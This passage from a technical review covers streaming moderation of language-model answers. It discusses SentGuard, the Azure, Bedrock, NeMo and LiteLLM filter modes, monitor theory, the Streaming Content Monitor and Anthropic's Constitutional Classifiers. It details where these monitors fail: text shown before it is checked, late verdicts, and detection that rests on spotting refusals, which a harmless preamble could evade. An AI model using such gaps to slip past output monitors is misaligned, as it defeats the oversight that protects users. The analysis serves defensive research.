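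A second experiment comes closer to explaining SentGuard's results. Yu and colleagues trained a version on complete answers only and compared it with the full SentGuard:

| Benchmark | Training data | Det@2 | MFDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | complete answers only | 61.3% | 8.87 |
| WildGuardTest | complete and partial answers | 88.7% | 2.58 |
| StreamSafe | complete answers only | 66.9% | 2.15 |
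| StreamSafe | complete and partial answers | 89.8% | 1.68 |

Partial answers clearly changed the model's behaviour. Changing the underlying model had much less effect. Versions with 3 to 30 billion parameters all scored between 89.5% and 89.8% for Det@2 on StreamSafe.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from better judgment and how much from a lower threshold for raising an alarm. Yu and colleagues say the improvement is more than a shift in threshold because it persists at later sentences, but a lower threshold would also raise detection there. Comparing the false alarm rates of the two versions would help to settle this, but the experiment reports only detection and timing.

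SentGuard's "sentences" also average only about ten tokens, because its splitter cuts after every comma as well as every full stop, question mark and exclamation mark. It would cut "To treat the child's fever, give four adult tablets every hour" after "fever". SentGuard can still connect the child with the dose, but only because it rereads the prefix. Cutting at commas can also separate a warning from the words it applies to. In "Take ten tablets at once, as some websites advise, and you could die", the first chunk reads as an instruction. If the splitter cut only at the full stop, the moderator would receive the warning before it had to decide.

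The splitter has no special rules for decimal numbers, web addresses, abbreviations or code. It would cut "2.5 ml" after "2." and the Python expression `os.path.join(folder, name)` after "os.", "path." and "folder,". Because SentGuard rereads the prefix, these cuts lose little context, but they add checks at points where the text makes no more sense than after an arbitrary token.

Text with too few punctuation marks is a bigger problem for a system that holds each chunk until the next boundary. A shopping list with one item per line or a short shell script may contain no commas or full stops. If the live system uses the same splitter, it would hold a 300-token list for 15 seconds at 20 tokens a second, then release it all at once. The training data also contain little text like this, because the step that creates partial answers discards any text after the last punctuation mark. The size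 of the problem is unclear because the published results don't separate prose from code or lists. An operator could also cut at line breaks or set a maximum chunk length, but a maximum length would bring back some of the fixed-size cuts that SentGuard was designed to avoid.

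## Holding text back or showing it first: Azure OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock

Wherever a system splits the stream, it must either hold each piece of text until the moderator has judged it or show the text first and risk exposing users to content that violates policy. Amazon Bedrock and Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models, hold text back by default but let customers choose to show it first.

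### Azure's two modes

In the default streaming mode described in Microsoft's *Content filtering*, Azure collects part of the answer in a buffer, runs its filter on it, and then either releases the text or ends the answer with an error. The user receives the answer in buffer-sized chunks. Microsoft doesn't state the buffer size or whether the filter rechecks earlier chunks, so it is unclear how well this mode handles a violation that spans two chunks.

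With the alternative, the Asynchronous Filter, Azure sends each token immediately, runs the filter in the background and stops the stream if the filter finds a violation. Microsoft promises to signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the violating content. At four characters per token, that is roughly 250 tokens, or 12.5 seconds at 20 tokens a second.

Even in the default mode, Azure completes a request without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The application can only tell by checking the filter results for an error message. Microsoft states this rule for requests in general, though its example is a request without streaming. An operator who needs every answer checked would have to withhold any text that comes with that error.

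### A request for song lyrics

Microsoft's documentation includes a recorded stream in which a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude" with the Asynchronous Filter switched on. The filter first rates the request safe for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The answer then arrives one token at a time, without any verdicts. After many tokens, the user receives two messages that contain only verdicts on the text already sent. The first rates the answer safe in the same four categories. The second reports protected material, Microsoft's term for known text such as lyrics and articles, and ends the stream.

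Each verdict has three character offsets, counted from the start of the prompt. `start_offset` and `end_offset` mark the text the verdict covers, and `check_offset` gives how much text the filter has fully moderated. The table also includes Microsoft's other sample, a harmless answer to "What is color?".

| Request | Verdict | `check_offset` | Text covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is color?" | safe | 44 | 44 to 198 |
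| "What is color?" | safe | 506 | 44 to 571 |
| Song lyrics | safe in four categories | 65 | 65 to 1056 |
| Song lyrics | protected material, stream stopped | 65 | 65 to 1056 |

The lyrics request is only 33 characters long, so the count presumably includes some formatting around it and the answer starts at offset 65. The stop signal then covers 991 characters, or about twelve seconds of streaming. Microsoft describes the offsets as coarse, so the range doesn't show exactly where the lyrics begin or end.

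The first verdict on the lyrics rates everything from 65 to 1056 as safe, but `check_offset` is still 65, so the filter hasn't finished checking any of the answer. The search for protected material was probably still running. An application that ignored `check_offset` and took this verdict as clearance would have been wrong, because the next message contradicted it.

In the harmless sample, the second verdict arrives after the signal that the answer is complete. An application that stops reading at that signal could miss a late violation, so it should keep reading until the stream closes. It also can't rely on `check_offset` reaching the end of the text, because in this sample the offset stops at 506 while the text runs to 571.

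Both verdicts on the harmless answer start at 44, where the answer seems to begin. This suggests the later check also covered the earlier text, which would help catch violations split across chunks. The answer is about 530 characters long, which is too short to show how far back the filter would check in a long one.

Some of the delay in the lyrics case may be unavoidable. The protected-material filter looks for sequences of tokens that also appear in an index of known texts (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*). Such a filter needs enough of the answer to distinguish a song's lyrics from a mention of its title. However, Microsoft warns that text it flags only after delivery may fall outside its Customer Copyright Commitment, under which it defends customers against copyright claims over AI output.

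### From approved customers to everyone

Microsoft initially planned to offer the option only to customers it had approved, for uses such as summarisation, search and writing assistance. When Zarfati announced in November 2023 that the option was coming soon, he explained that users might receive harmful passages that the default mode would have blocked at once.

Microsoft soon lifted the restriction, announcing in *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* that the Asynchronous Filter was available to all customers. The announcement appeared in the same group of updates as a May 2024 API release. In October 2024, an outdated comparison table in the documentation still limited the option to approved customers.

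Developers also have a practical reason to switch. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a toolkit for building AI applications, passes on users' advice to choose the Asynchronous Filter when Azure's answers arrive slowly and in big chunks. The default mode is designed to send text in chunks, so switching gives up a safety check to fix what looks like a performance problem.

### The same choice in Bedrock, NeMo and LiteLLM

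Bedrock offers the same two policies. In its default synchronous mode, it scans one or more chunks before sending them. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and blocks later chunks once a scan finds a violation. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* gives no limit comparable to Azure's 1,000 characters, so a customer can't tell from it how much bad text might get through. Asynchronous mode also can't mask personal data.

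In synchronous mode, Bedrock scans every chunk before sending it, so a correct verdict arrives before the text reaches the user. AWS describes this as better accuracy, which is slightly misleading because scanning earlier doesn't make a classifier's verdict more likely to be right.

NeMo Guardrails shows each chunk before checking it unless the operator turns off a setting called `stream_first`. If a check fails, NeMo sends an error message and ends the stream. NVIDIA's blog post on streaming recommends a configuration with `stream_first` on. It says that objectionable text might already have reached the user by the time the error arrives, and that the application has to deal with this. The post also says that checking chunk by chunk "ensures partial outputs don't expose unsafe content", but this can be true only with `stream_first` off, and only for violations that the checks recognise.

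The post also lists delayed detection as the safety risk of turning streaming off. Detection does come later without streaming, but the user hasn't received any of the text by then, so the delay doesn't expose anyone to it.

NeMo's default may not gain much speed. NVIDIA's configuration guide describes a sequence in which the user waits for the buffer to fill under either setting, so showing the chunk before checking it saves only the time of one check. The blog post describes tokens going out as the model writes them, which would save far more. An operator should probably measure the time saved before accepting the extra exposure to unchecked text.

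LiteLLM can send a model's answers to Bedrock's checks and control when the text is released. By default, it withholds the whole answer until the complete text passes a single scan, then delivers it all at once.

Operators who find this too slow can let the text through and scan it once at the end, which LiteLLM calls "detect-and-log, not prevention". They can also have LiteLLM scan at intervals, either pausing the stream for each scan or scanning in the background while the stream continues. With background scans, LiteLLM delays the signal that the answer is complete until the last scan has finished, so an application can't mistake an answer for finished while a verdict is pending, as it could in Azure's harmless sample.

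The table shows how much a user has received when a check catches a violation:

| System and setting | Text the user has received |
|---|---|
| Azure, default | earlier chunks |
| Azure, Asynchronous Filter | up to about 1,000 characters around or after the violation |
| Bedrock, synchronous (default) | earlier chunks |
| Bedrock, asynchronous | everything sent before the scan finished, with no stated limit |
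| NeMo, `stream_first` on (default) | earlier chunks and the flagged one, which has 200 new tokens by default |
| NeMo, `stream_first` off | earlier chunks |
| LiteLLM, default | nothing |
| LiteLLM, one scan after delivery | the whole answer |

The earlier chunks may still contain the first half of a violation.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce by stopping

The computer security paper *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and ends the program when the next step would break a rule. A moderator that can only cut an answer short is a monitor of this kind, with tokens as the steps.

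Schneider shows that any rule such a monitor enforces must meet three conditions. The first is that each run of the program can be judged by itself. A rule that a chatbot must give men and women the same advice fails this condition, because no single answer shows whether the chatbot broke the rule.

The other two conditions concern unfinished runs. Write $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ for "the answer $\sigma$ obeys the rule", $\tau\sigma$ for the prefix $\tau$ followed by more text $\sigma$, and $\sigma[..i]$ for the first $i$ tokens of $\sigma$. The second condition is that later text can never repair a violation:

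$$\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for every } \sigma,\ \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma)$$

The third is that every violation shows up after a finite number of tokens:

$$\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for some } i,\ \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i])$$

Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties, a technical term that doesn't refer to whether the content is harmful. "Never print this password" is a safety property because once the password is in the text, nothing that follows can take it out. "Always include a warning to see a doctor" isn't, because an answer without the warning could still add it in the next sentence. A monitor that can only stop the answer can't make the model write the warning, but it could enforce a weaker rule that no answer continues past 200 words without one.

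The second condition follows because the monitor can check only the text generated so far. If a prefix breaks the rule but a longer answer would obey it, the model might stop before writing the rest. The monitor must therefore block the prefix, which also blocks the longer answer.

Schneider also assumes the monitor can prevent the next step. His counterexample is a rule that limits how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource. A monitor can't enforce this by halting the program, because time keeps passing, but it can enforce a limit counted in program steps.

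The Asynchronous Filter lacks this control over individual tokens because each one is sent before the filter has checked it. It therefore can't enforce the rule "the user never sees a violation", however good its classifiers are. Its guarantee amounts to a weaker rule, that no answer runs more than about 1,000 characters past a violation. Azure could in principle enforce that rule by pausing the stream whenever the filter fell too far behind, but Microsoft doesn't say whether it does. A limit on how many seconds a violation stays on the screen would be harder to guarantee, because stopping the model doesn't remove text from the user's device.

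### A false claim that the next paragraph refutes

Suppose a policy forbids false medical claims unless the answer goes on to refute them. A user asks about a common myth, and the model writes:

> Antibiotics cure flu within two days.
>
> Many people believe this, but it is wrong. A virus causes flu, and antibiotics only work against bacteria.

The first paragraph breaks the policy on its own, but the complete answer obeys it, so the policy fails Schneider's second condition. Two requirements from *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) help explain the problem. Soundness means that everything the outside world sees must obey the policy, and transparency means that the monitor must not change the meaning of a run that already obeys the policy.

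A monitor that can only stop the answer can't be both sound and transparent. If it stops at the claim about antibiotics, it cuts off an acceptable answer, which breaks transparency. If it lets the claim through and the model ends there, the user is left with a falsehood, which breaks soundness.

The operator could switch to a stricter policy that forbids false claims even when the answer refutes them. A monitor can enforce this policy by stopping the answer, and it would still block everything the original policy forbids. But as Schneider notes, a stricter policy may also forbid acceptable behaviour or, in the extreme case, everything. Here, the monitor would raise a false alarm whenever an answer discussed a medical myth.

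Ligatti and colleagues then consider monitors that can delete steps or add new ones. These abilities don't help if any sequence of steps is possible and the monitor must pass on each step of an acceptable run before it processes the next. When the claim arrives, such a monitor has to change or withhold it in case the answer ends there. If the refutation follows, the full answer is acceptable, but the monitor has already failed to pass on the claim when it should have.

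Once the monitor may delay the text, the situation changes completely. It can then release text whenever the answer so far obeys the policy, and otherwise hold the new text until the answer obeys the policy again:

| Answer so far | Obeys the policy? | Monitor that can only stop | Monitor that can hold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | no | stops the answer | holds the claim |
| Claim and refutation | yes | never gets this far | releases both |
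| Claim, then "Ask your doctor for some today." | no | never gets this far | keeps holding |

In this example, the user would wait about a second for the claim and its refutation. If the refutation never came, the user would see only the text before the claim. Ligatti and colleagues prove that a monitor of this kind can enforce any rule on finite runs, provided a program can decide from each run alone whether that run obeys the rule.

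Azure's default mode holds text for one buffer at a time. If the buffer ends after "two days.", the filter checks the text without the refutation. LiteLLM's default avoids this problem, and any need to forecast where an answer is heading, by holding the whole answer. But it is stricter than necessary, because it withholds the entire answer if the scan fails. Ligatti and colleagues' monitor would still deliver the longest beginning that obeys the policy.

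The theorem also assumes that the monitor always judges the text correctly, which no AI moderator does. Holding back each answer until the moderator has checked it keeps users from seeing violations that would otherwise be flagged too late, but if the moderator detects 80% of violating answers, the other 20% still reach users in full.

A monitor can sometimes safely let the claim through if what comes next is known in advance. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a system that closes all open files whenever a program exits, so a monitor can allow a file to stay open for a while. A health website could similarly add a fixed correction after every myth its chatbot quotes. The monitor wouldn't have to predict whether the correction will come, because the website's own software adds it, but a user who closes the page early would still miss it.

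The monitor could also add the correction itself. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a San Francisco cable car, where passengers must show a ticket before or after boarding. If someone boards without showing one, the monitor immediately inserts the missing step. If the passenger then shows a ticket anyway, the repetition does no harm. A moderator could likewise insert "Antibiotics don't work against flu" directly after the claim, and if the model then refuted itself, the answer would only be repetitive. This works for false claims that have a known correction, but not for a leaked password, because adding text can't make it secret again.

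### Taking text back from the screen

An application that shows text first can still remove it afterwards. Microsoft strongly recommends that customers using the Asynchronous Filter read the verdicts as they arrive and act on them, for example by redacting the text. The offsets count from the start of the prompt, not the answer, so the application has to convert them before it can delete the marked passage and show a notice in its place. In the lyrics example, the marked passage seems to be everything the user has received.

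Quick removal limits how much people read. The 991 characters in that example are about 185 words, which arrive in roughly twelve seconds. Someone reading at 240 words a minute would have read about 50 of them by then. Removing the other 135 could matter a great deal if the text is a long passage of dangerous instructions, but a card number or an insult does its harm within the first few words.

The application should also delete the passage from the conversation history. Chat applications usually send earlier messages back to the model with each new question, so the model could otherwise repeat or continue the removed text.

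A false alarm leaves the user with an incomplete answer or an error if the system holds text back, but if the system shows text first, a paragraph disappears while the user is reading it. In the antibiotics example, an application that shows text first could wait for the next paragraph before retracting anything. The acceptable answer would stay intact, but the user would see the false claim without its refutation for a few seconds.

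An application can retract only the copies of the text that it controls. A user may already have copied the text or taken a screenshot, and a screen reader may have read it aloud. The output may also go to another program, such as a customer-service system that forwards each sentence as a text message or a coding tool that runs each command as soon as it is complete. Deleting the words from the chat window doesn't recall the message or undo the command.

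## Training a moderator on unfinished answers: the Streaming Content Monitor

Holding text until a moderator has judged it helps only if the judgment is right, and most moderators are trained on complete answers. Li and colleagues measured how well such moderators judge unfinished ones. They then trained a replacement, the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

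### Running a full-answer moderator on every prefix

Li and colleagues trained four classifiers to classify each complete answer as a whole. One was based on ModernBERT, a model that reads text in both directions, and three on open language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They then ran the same classifiers after every token, treating each prefix as a complete answer, and stopped the answer once the classifier had flagged enough prefixes. For each classifier, they chose the combination of required flags (1 to 10) and minimum score for a flag (0.5 to 0.9) that gave the best macro F1.

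| Classifier | Text judged | Macro F1 | Harmful answers caught | Acceptable answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | complete answer | 96.44 | 96.0% | 3.1% |
| ModernBERT | every prefix | 93.21 | 96.5% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | complete answer | 95.74 | 94.5% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | every prefix | 88.77 | 90.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | complete answer | 98.19 | 98.3% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | every prefix | 87.79 | 98.7% | 20.8% |
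| Qwen2.5-7B | complete answer | 92.75 | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | every prefix | 78.60 | 98.4% | 36.8% |

Switching from complete text to prefixes mainly increases false alarms. The 7B classifier caught more harmful answers on prefixes than on complete text, but the share of acceptable answers it let through fell from 93.29% to 63.18%. Only the 0.5B classifier missed noticeably more harmful answers on prefixes.

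The paper's introduction stresses a different problem, that these moderators stop harmful answers late because they judge better with more text. That may also be true, but the table can't show it, since a stop at the last token still counts as a catch. Yu and colleagues did find that the version of SentGuard trained only on complete answers detected harm later.

Part of the increase is to be expected, because the classifier checks each answer hundreds of times. The 7B result also looks suspiciously like that of a much cruder moderator. Suppose a rule ignored the answer and stopped every reply to a harmful prompt. Applied to the whole of FineHarm, the dataset that Li and colleagues built for these tests, it would score almost the same:

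| | Stop every answer to a harmful prompt | Qwen2.5-7B on every prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 78.3 | 78.6 |
| Harmful answers caught | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Acceptable answers stopped | 37.5% | 36.8% |

Similar totals don't prove that the classifier stopped the same answers the rule would have, and it isn't clear whether the classifier received the prompt. It may not have needed the prompt, since refusals usually mention what was requested. My best guess is that the totals were similar because the classifier stopped nearly anything on a dangerous subject, including refusals.

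Both of the larger Qwen classifiers ended up with the strictest setting in the search, a score of 0.9 and ten flags. A stricter setting might have removed more false alarms, so the search's limited range may explain some of the gap.

### How FineHarm labels individual words

FineHarm contains 29,082 pairs of prompts and answers, and 12,837 of the answers are harmful. Most of the pairs come from WildGuard, an existing safety dataset with answers from nine models, including GPT-4. To get more harmful examples, Li and colleagues also had an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 answer prompts. They settled the labels by a majority vote of three existing moderators.

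A language model then split each answer into sentences and labelled each sentence harmful or harmless. Li and colleagues kept a harmful answer only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a benign answer only if it had none. They marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful, and all other words as benign.

In "To treat the child's fever, give four adult tablets every hour", this rule marks "treat", "child's", "fever", "give", "adult", "tablets" and "hour". It leaves out "four" and "every", although they make the dose so dangerous. It also marks "treat" and "fever", which come before anything harmful, so a monitor trained on these labels has to predict how the sentence will end. This is a kind of forecasting, but it extends only to the end of the current sentence. If three harmless sentences precede the dose, all their words are labelled benign.

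The filter removed 45% of the benign answers, reducing them from 29,564 to 16,245, but only 9% of the harmful ones. The instructions required the labelling model to mark sentences that were merely sensitive as well as harmful ones, which probably explains much of the difference. For example, if the model marked the myth about antibiotics and flu, the filter would remove an answer that states the myth and then refutes it.

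This fits SCM's assumption that harmful tokens occur only in harmful answers, which is close to Schneider's condition that later text never repairs a violation. But it also removes many of the acceptable answers that a streaming moderator is most likely to stop by mistake, so false alarm rates measured on FineHarm are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use.

Li and colleagues compared their labels with three alternatives, training the 1.5B version of SCM on each:

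| Tokens labelled harmful | Macro F1 | Acceptable answers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences | 97.91 | 2.1% |
| every token of a harmful answer | 95.38 | 5.7% |
| words GPT-4o-mini deleted to make the answer harmless | 92.76 | 5.6% |
| tokens whose probability differs greatly between an uncensored model and a safety-trained one | 89.92 | 17.4% |

The method in the second row needs no word or sentence labels. It copies the answer's label to every token, and this alone recovers about three quarters of the improvement over the full-answer classifier of the same size, which scored 87.79 on prefixes. The part-of-speech labels add another 2.5 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from training the model to classify at every token, whichever reasonable labels it learns from.

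### Two scorers and a consistency rule

SCM is a Qwen2.5 model with two small scorers in place of its usual output layer. At each token $i$ of the answer, the model computes a hidden state, a vector of numbers that reflects the prompt and the answer so far. The token scorer turns this into a probability of harm, $c_i$. The whole-answer scorer, used only in training, does the same with the hidden state at the last token, giving $c_{\text{hol}}$.

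The training minimises

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}$$

where $L_{\text{tok}}$ and $L_{\text{hol}}$ measure the errors of the two scorers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights. The third term penalises contradictions between them:

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\left(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}} \cdot \max_i c_i\right)$$

This term expresses the rule that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token. If the whole answer scores 0.9 but the highest token score is 0.2, the penalty is $-\log 0.28$, or 1.27. If the highest token score is 0.95, the penalty drops to 0.05. The term does little to enforce Li and colleagues' other rule, that every token of a benign answer should count as benign. If the whole answer scores 0.1 but one token scores 0.9, the penalty is only 0.01.

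Without the consistency term, the 7B SCM caught 92.4% of harmful answers instead of 97.2%, and its false alarms fell from 2.3% to 0.7%, as expected from the formula. The 0.5B model changed in the same way, while the 1.5B model caught fewer harmful answers and raised more false alarms.

Li and colleagues argue that the whole-answer scorer gives the token scores some knowledge of the likely continuation. This is possible, since both scorers share one underlying model, and dropping the whole-answer loss cut the 7B model's macro F1 from 97.45 to 90.78. But these figures don't measure how early the alarm came. The consistency term takes the maximum score over all tokens, so a high score on the last token satisfies it as well as a high score on the tenth.

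SCM processes each new token once, without reprocessing the prefix, so it can keep pace with the chat model. In a speed test by Li and colleagues, checking a token took slightly less time than generating one with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The monitor can therefore run one token behind, although a monitor as large as the chat model would roughly double the computation.

### Stopping after k harmful tokens

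A single high score doesn't have to end the answer. SCM counts the tokens that score at least $\theta$ and stops at the first token $i$ for which

$$\sum_{j=1}^{i} \mathbb{1}(c_j \ge \theta) \ge k$$

The flagged tokens needn't be consecutive, and the count never resets, so isolated mistakes add up over a long answer.

As $k$ rises from 1 to 10, precision rises from about 84% to 98% and recall falls from about 99% to 91%. Given FineHarm's mix of answers, these figures imply a false alarm rate of roughly 15% at $k = 1$ and 1.5% at $k = 10$. Li and colleagues suggest a small $k$ for children's products and a larger one for customer service, where wrongly interrupted answers annoy people. Their main results use $k = 4$.

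Requiring four flags can let a short violation through. Suppose each word is one token and nothing in the fever sentence looks harmful until "adult". The monitor can then flag only three tokens, "adult", "tablets" and "hour", so the overdose gets through unless more harmful text follows. FineHarm hardly tests this case because its harmful answers average over 400 words, and about a third of those words are marked harmful.

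On FineHarm, SCM recovers nearly everything that the full-answer classifiers lost on prefixes:

| Model size | Full-answer classifier, complete answers | Full-answer classifier, every prefix | SCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| 1.5B | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| 7B | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

The 7B monitor beats the 7B classifier that reads complete answers, but this is weak evidence for SCM because that classifier also did worse than its 0.5B counterpart and may have trained badly. The 1.5B row is a fairer comparison, and there SCM comes within 0.3 points of the classifier.

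Results outside FineHarm are much weaker. On ToxicChat, a dataset of conversations between users and AI systems, SCM-7B caught 43% of the harmful examples and flagged 3.9% of the benign ones. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech and harmless statements, it caught 69% but flagged 25% of the benign text. Li and colleagues note that it still beat two older toxicity classifiers on both datasets, with macro F1 scores of about 70 and 71.

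Different definitions of harm probably explain some of the drop. FineHarm may also let a monitor score higher by recognising how the uncensored Llama model writes. Before filtering, that model produced about 41% of the harmful answers and apparently none of the benign ones, since the benign total equals the number taken from WildGuard.

### How early is 18%?

SCM read 18% of a harmful answer's tokens on average before stopping it. It stopped about half of these answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. For a harmful answer of average length, 18% is about 75 words, which take about five seconds to generate at 20 tokens a second.

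This is measured from the start of the answer, not from where the violation begins. Li and colleagues report that harmful words are spread roughly evenly over the length of the answers. If that were also true within each answer, the fourth harmful word would arrive after about 12 words, or 3% of the text. Real answers are less regular, so this doesn't show that SCM is slow, only that a monitor could stop at 18% without forecasting anything. FineHarm's sentence labels could be used to measure the delay from the first harmful sentence, but the paper doesn't report it.

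One example suggests that SCM may anticipate harmful content. In an answer that first condemns poaching and then continues "However, for those who are determined", SCM responded to "However", before the instructions began. FineHarm never labels conjunctions as harmful, so the monitor must have learned this indirectly. The evidence would be more convincing with a count of how often SCM responds to "However" when harmless text follows.

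The bigger complication is that SCM reads the prompt, and 12,677 of FineHarm's 12,837 harmful answers (99%) are replies to harmful prompts. A monitor could therefore rate an answer as very likely to be harmful before its first token arrives.

But SCM clearly uses the answer, not just the prompt. More than a third of the benign answers are also replies to harmful prompts, and SCM lets nearly all of them through. Even if every false alarm from the 1.5B monitor fell on this group, it would have stopped only about 6% of these answers.

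But the monitor may need to read very little of the answer. Benign replies to harmful prompts average 163 words, compared with 416 for harmful replies, and many of the benign ones are presumably refusals. Once the prompt looks dangerous, the monitor mainly has to detect whether the model is refusing, and a refusal like "I'm sorry, but I can't" is recognizable within a few tokens. Detecting refusals would be enough to produce early stops and good scores.

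The dataset has only 160 harmful answers to harmless prompts, so a test set made from a tenth of the data would contain about 16. SCM could miss all of them and lose just over one percentage point of recall. Li and colleagues don't report separate results for these answers, or for a monitor that isn't given the prompt.

### Separating the prompt from the outcome

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) comes closer to measuring what the prompt contributes. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, which produced 41,944 usable prompt-answer pairs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then judged whether each answer complied with a malicious intent. Two people checked 1,050 of the pairs, and all three verdicts matched on 90% of them.

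Although 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, only 3.66% of the answers were harmful. The prompt and answer labels agreed in 50.46% of pairs, only slightly more than the roughly 47% expected by chance. Whether an answer was harmful also depended heavily on the model. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, 159 did so from exactly one and only 18 from all seven.

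The 50.46% is weaker evidence against prompt checks than it seems, because roughly five in six of the malicious prompts came from collections of prompt injections, which are attempts to override a system's instructions. An injection can be malicious without asking for anything a content policy forbids. The figure therefore depends both on whether models resist harmful requests and on whether the two labels mean the same thing.

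Mishra and colleagues then trained five classifiers on prompts with complete answers and tested them on different amounts of each answer. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.036 on this test set.

| Classifier | Prompt only | Prompt and complete answer |
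|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 |

Four of the five classifiers reach more than half of their full score with the prompt alone. The exception is Llama Guard 3, the best of the five, which gets almost all of its score from the answer. The prompt-only figures may be too low, because the classifiers were trained with answers and then tested without them.

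With the first 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full scores, and four of them had most of that gain after 10%. Mishra and colleagues and Li and colleagues both tested classifiers trained on complete answers, but differences between their tests could explain why only Li and colleagues found a collapse. Mishra and colleagues scored one prefix of each answer at a time, using a measure that depends only on whether harmful answers rank above harmless ones. Li and colleagues applied a fixed threshold after every token and ended the answer after a handful of flags. A classifier can rank prefixes well and still raise far too many alarms in the second kind of test.

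Mishra and colleagues didn't run a complete monitor that stops answers, so they can't say how many safe answers it would interrupt. A live system would also have trouble checking an answer at 30% of its length, because the full length isn't known until the answer ends.

Their results fit the idea that the early signal is mostly the difference between refusing and complying. In their example, one model answers a request to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi with "I can't help" and another with "Sure! Here is how", so the first words show whether the model will comply. They acknowledge that an attacker could get the model to start with a harmless preamble instead. Neither team reports separate results for such answers.

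## Judging each prefix by how the answer ends: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Li and colleagues had to label individual words to train SCM. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, labels only the finished answer and gives every prefix the same label. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an input classifier that checks the user's prompt and an output classifier that checks the answer as the model writes it.

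The classifiers target a narrow danger: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Someone without training would need many good answers in a row to build such a weapon. In the paper's simplified model, each step of a process succeeds 95% of the time with fully detailed help and 50% of the time with half the detail. A ten-step process would succeed 60% of the time with full detail, but only 0.1% with half.

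### From written rules to training data

The "constitution" is a list of forbidden and permitted topics in plain language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include high-school chemistry and common medications. A language model without safety training writes questions on these topics, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out refusals. Anthropic then translates and paraphrases the examples and applies known jailbreak techniques to them, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

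The permitted topics helped the classifier catch harm as well as avoid false alarms. Adding the examples generated from them improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because the classifier could better distinguish a chemistry lesson from instructions for making a weapon.

### A score for the whole answer at every token

The output classifier is a language model with an extra layer that turns its hidden state at each token into a score. The score after $t$ tokens estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. Training minimises

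$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_t)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $p_t$ is the score after $t$ tokens. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ equals $-\log p_t$ for a harmful answer and $-\log(1-p_t)$ for a harmless one. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ measures how well the model still predicts the next token, which helps to keep the training stable. A harmful answer of 200 tokens therefore supplies 200 prefixes, all with the label "harmful", even the one that consists only of the first word.

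In use, the system stops the answer at the first token whose score exceeds a threshold. SCM waits for several harmful tokens, but here one is enough, and the system can't undo the stop if later scores fall. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training by gradually replacing the current score $s_t$ with the highest score so far:

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} s_\tau$$

The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. From then on, a high score at token 10 counts against a harmless answer at every later token too. Using the maximum from the start could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would receive a correction.

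Later papers disagree about whether this is a streaming classifier. Li and colleagues group it with moderators that typically need complete answers and "do not natively support streaming detection", whereas Kavumba and colleagues write that it trains on partial outputs. Kavumba and colleagues are right, because the loss covers every prefix and Sharma and colleagues designed the output classifier to stop answers midway. In their tests, treating classification as next-token prediction, as the input classifier does, was more accurate, but they chose an extra scoring layer because it made streaming simpler. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on an open streaming moderator, also lists Anthropic's classifier as a streaming one. The confusion may come from the automated tests, most of which scored complete answers.

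### What the score estimates

Kavumba and colleagues object that final labels mark words such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they occur in a harmful answer. That is true of a single example, but many harmless answers begin with the same words. If a share $q$ of the training answers with a given prefix end up harmful, the average loss on that prefix is

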